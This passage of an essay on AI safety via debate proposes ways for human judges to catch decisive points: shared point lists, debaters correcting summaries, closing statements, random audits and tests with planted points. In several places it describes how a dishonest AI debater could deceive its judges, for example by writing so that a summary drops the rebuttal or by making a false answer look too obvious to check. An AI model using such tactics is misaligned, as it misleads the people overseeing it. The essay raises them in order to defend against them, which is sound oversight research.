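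A list of the points in dispute may be the most useful aid. In building cases, English courts use a table called a Scott schedule, which has a row for each alleged defect, a column for each side's comments and a space for the judge's decision. The judge can compare both positions on a point without searching two documents. SCOTXblog's *Study compares reading on e-readers, monitors, and paper* calls such comparison an advantage of paper briefs, which a reader can spread out on a desk.

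The debaters should agree on the list where they can, but a dishonest debater has an incentive to keep the decisive point off it. So each side should be able to add a few rows without the other's consent. The judge could read the list first and use it to decide which passages to read closely.

In a survey published in the Colorado Lawyer (2018), about 70% of the 192 appellate judges who responded agreed that they like charts and diagrams, especially in place of long explanations. The survey measured judges' preferences rather than their understanding or memory. No experiment seems to have tested whether visual aids make a judge less likely to miss a decisive point.

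### What a summary can lose

Judges have relied more and more on other people's summaries. Copus reports that appellate judges went from one law clerk each to three or four as caseloads grew. An AI model could summarize a debate for its judge in seconds, but if the summary omits the decisive point, the judge may never learn of it.

AI summaries tend to lose qualifications. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific texts. The odds that a summary stated a finding too broadly were nearly five times as high for the models as for human writers. Newer models may do better, but this error is serious in a debate, where the winning objection may well be that a claim holds only under certain conditions. Nobody appears to have measured how often clerks' memoranda leave out a point that would have changed the result.

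Whether a summary helps depends on how much of the transcript the judge has time to read. Suppose the summary includes the decisive point in 85% of debates. A judge who can read only 28% of the transcript would find the point far more often by reading the summary than by reading passages at random. But if the judge has time for the whole transcript, it would be better to read it all and use the summary only as a guide.

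If every debate uses the same summarizer, debaters in training could learn which points it tends to drop, and a dishonest debater could write so that the summary leaves out the rebuttal to its lie. A summarizer built from the same model as the debaters may also share their blind spots.

The debaters are in the best position to notice what the summary omits. Both could see it before the judge does, and each could add up to 50 words on what is missing, with a reference to the passage. The two additions would take the judge about 25 seconds to read. Similarly, Division Two of California's Fourth District Court of Appeal sends the lawyers a draft opinion before oral argument so that they can tell the judges what it gets wrong.

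### When the judge reads the point but misjudges it

Debate experiments have found little benefit from letting judges ask questions, but the judges in those experiments could ask whatever they liked. A narrower use of questions might work better. Before deciding, the judge could name the point that seems decisive and ask the side it hurts for its best answer. If the judge has settled on the wrong point, this would give the honest debater a chance to say so.

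Each side could also write a closing statement of about 100 words, naming the one passage that should decide the debate and explaining why the other side's reply fails. If both write at the same time, neither gains by going last. The judge could still choose the wrong passage, but would be choosing between two passages instead of searching a whole transcript.

Requiring written reasons may help if judges know about the requirement in advance. In a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock, people read the evidence in a murder case in different orders, and those who read the incriminating evidence first were more likely to think the defendant guilty. The effect disappeared among people who learned before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, but not among those who learned this afterwards. So the protocol should tell judges at the start that they will have to explain their verdict,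 and should ask for their reasons before the verdict. It is probably most useful to ask for the losing side's best point and why it isn't enough, since a judge who can't explain that may have picked the wrong winner.

Several judges are more likely than one to notice a point, but a vote can waste this advantage. If three judges each have an independent 50% chance of noticing the decisive point, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. The chance that two or more will is still only 50%, so a judge who notices it alone will often be outvoted.

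The judges therefore need to share what they found before they vote. Open discussion is an unreliable way to do this. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups tend to discuss what all their members already know and neglect what only one of them knows. Carro and colleagues likewise found no improvement when people discussed a debate. It may work better to have each judge first write down the most important passage, and then have all three read all the listed passages. Three judges have to do three times as much reading as one, though, so using three won't be worthwhile for most debates.

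### Dividing time between debates

Suppose a team has 20 hours to judge 100 debates. It could spend 12 minutes on each, or it could look at each for six minutes and use the remaining ten hours to read 20 of them in full, at 30 minutes each. The second plan is better if the team can tell which 20 need the extra time.

The value of a full reading is the expected gain in accuracy multiplied by the harm a wrong verdict would do. The three examples below are invented.

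| Debate | Chance that the quick verdict is right | Chance after a full reading | Cost of a wrong verdict | Value of a full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, low stakes | 55% | 85% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Fairly certain, low stakes | 90% | 95% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Fairly certain, high stakes | 90% | 95% | 10 | 0.50 |

High stakes can justify a full reading even when the quick verdict seems safe. Someone should rate the stakes before the debate begins, based on how people will use the answer, so that the debaters can't influence the rating.

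The team would have to estimate the first column from the judges' confidence, which was a poor guide in the detective debates. Debaters could also learn to make a false answer look so obvious that nobody checks it. A statistical model of past verdicts, like the one Copus proposed for courts, could flag surprising decisions but not routine mistakes.

Random audits guard against both problems. The team could use five of its 20 full readings on debates picked at random from those that seemed safe, and assign them to judges who don't know the first verdict. If 10% of the quick verdicts are wrong, five audits have only a 41% chance of finding a mistake. After 20 batches, though, the team would have 100 audits and could estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points.

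Audits can also deter lying during training. Suppose a debater gains one point whenever a lie wins and loses points whenever an audit exposes the lie. If the team audits 5% of debates, the penalty must exceed 19 points to deter lying, because at 19 the expected gain (0.95 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.05 × 19). With a penalty that large, an auditor's mistake would seriously harm an honest debater, so it may be better to audit more debates and lower the penalty.

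### Testing judges with a planted point

Developers could test a debate protocol by planting a decisive point in a debate and counting how often judges miss it. Airports test their security staff similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

1. Researchers write debates that judges decide about evenly, then prepare a 40-word passage for each that settles the question, such as the date on a receipt.
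2. They insert the passage in one of several places: under a heading, at the start of a paragraph, in the middle of one, in a footnote or in the last turn. They keep the length and the opponent's reply the same, and one group of judges gets no passage at all.
3. The judges have a fixed time to read, and the software records what appears on their screens.
4. After the verdict, the judges say which of several short passages they remember from the debate. Some of these are fakes.
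5. Judges who decided wrongly then see the planted passage and may change their verdict.

If a judge never opened the passage, the problem was that they didn't read it. If they opened it but don't remember it, and they change the verdict on seeing it again, they probably overlooked it. If they remember it and still won't change the verdict, they misunderstood it or gave it too little weight. Hypothetical results for three places show how the researchers could use these distinctions.

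| Place of the passage | Judges who opened it | Judges who remembered it | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a heading | 98% | 90% | 85% |
| Middle of a paragraph | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Footnote | 40% | 30% | 62% |

Given these results, developers should ban footnotes, because most judges never open them. Judges open the paragraph that contains the decisive passage but often overlook the passage itself, so better headings might help more than extra time.

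People can look directly at something without noticing it. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for signs of cancer. Twenty didn't notice the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. Screen records alone would therefore overstate how much judges take in, so the test also needs the memory questions.

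Researchers need about 140 judgments for each place they put the decisive point to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 20% and a 35% miss rate. They can test AI judges and summarizers much more cheaply. Nelson Liu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, moving the document that contained an answer to different positions in a long prompt. The language models of the time used the document best when it was at the beginning or the end, and often missed it in the middle.

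People who know that every debate contains a planted point will search for it, so the test may underestimate how much they miss in ordinary work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images had one, but 30% when only 1% did. Developers could therefore also plant points in a small share of routine debates, without telling judges which ones, and discard the verdicts from those debates.

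A single sentence is also easier to catch than many real decisive points. An honest debater may need the judge to combine a date in the first turn with a delivery time in the third, and skimming didn't improve this sort of inference in Duggan and Payne's experiment. Some planted points should therefore come in two halves, several pages apart.
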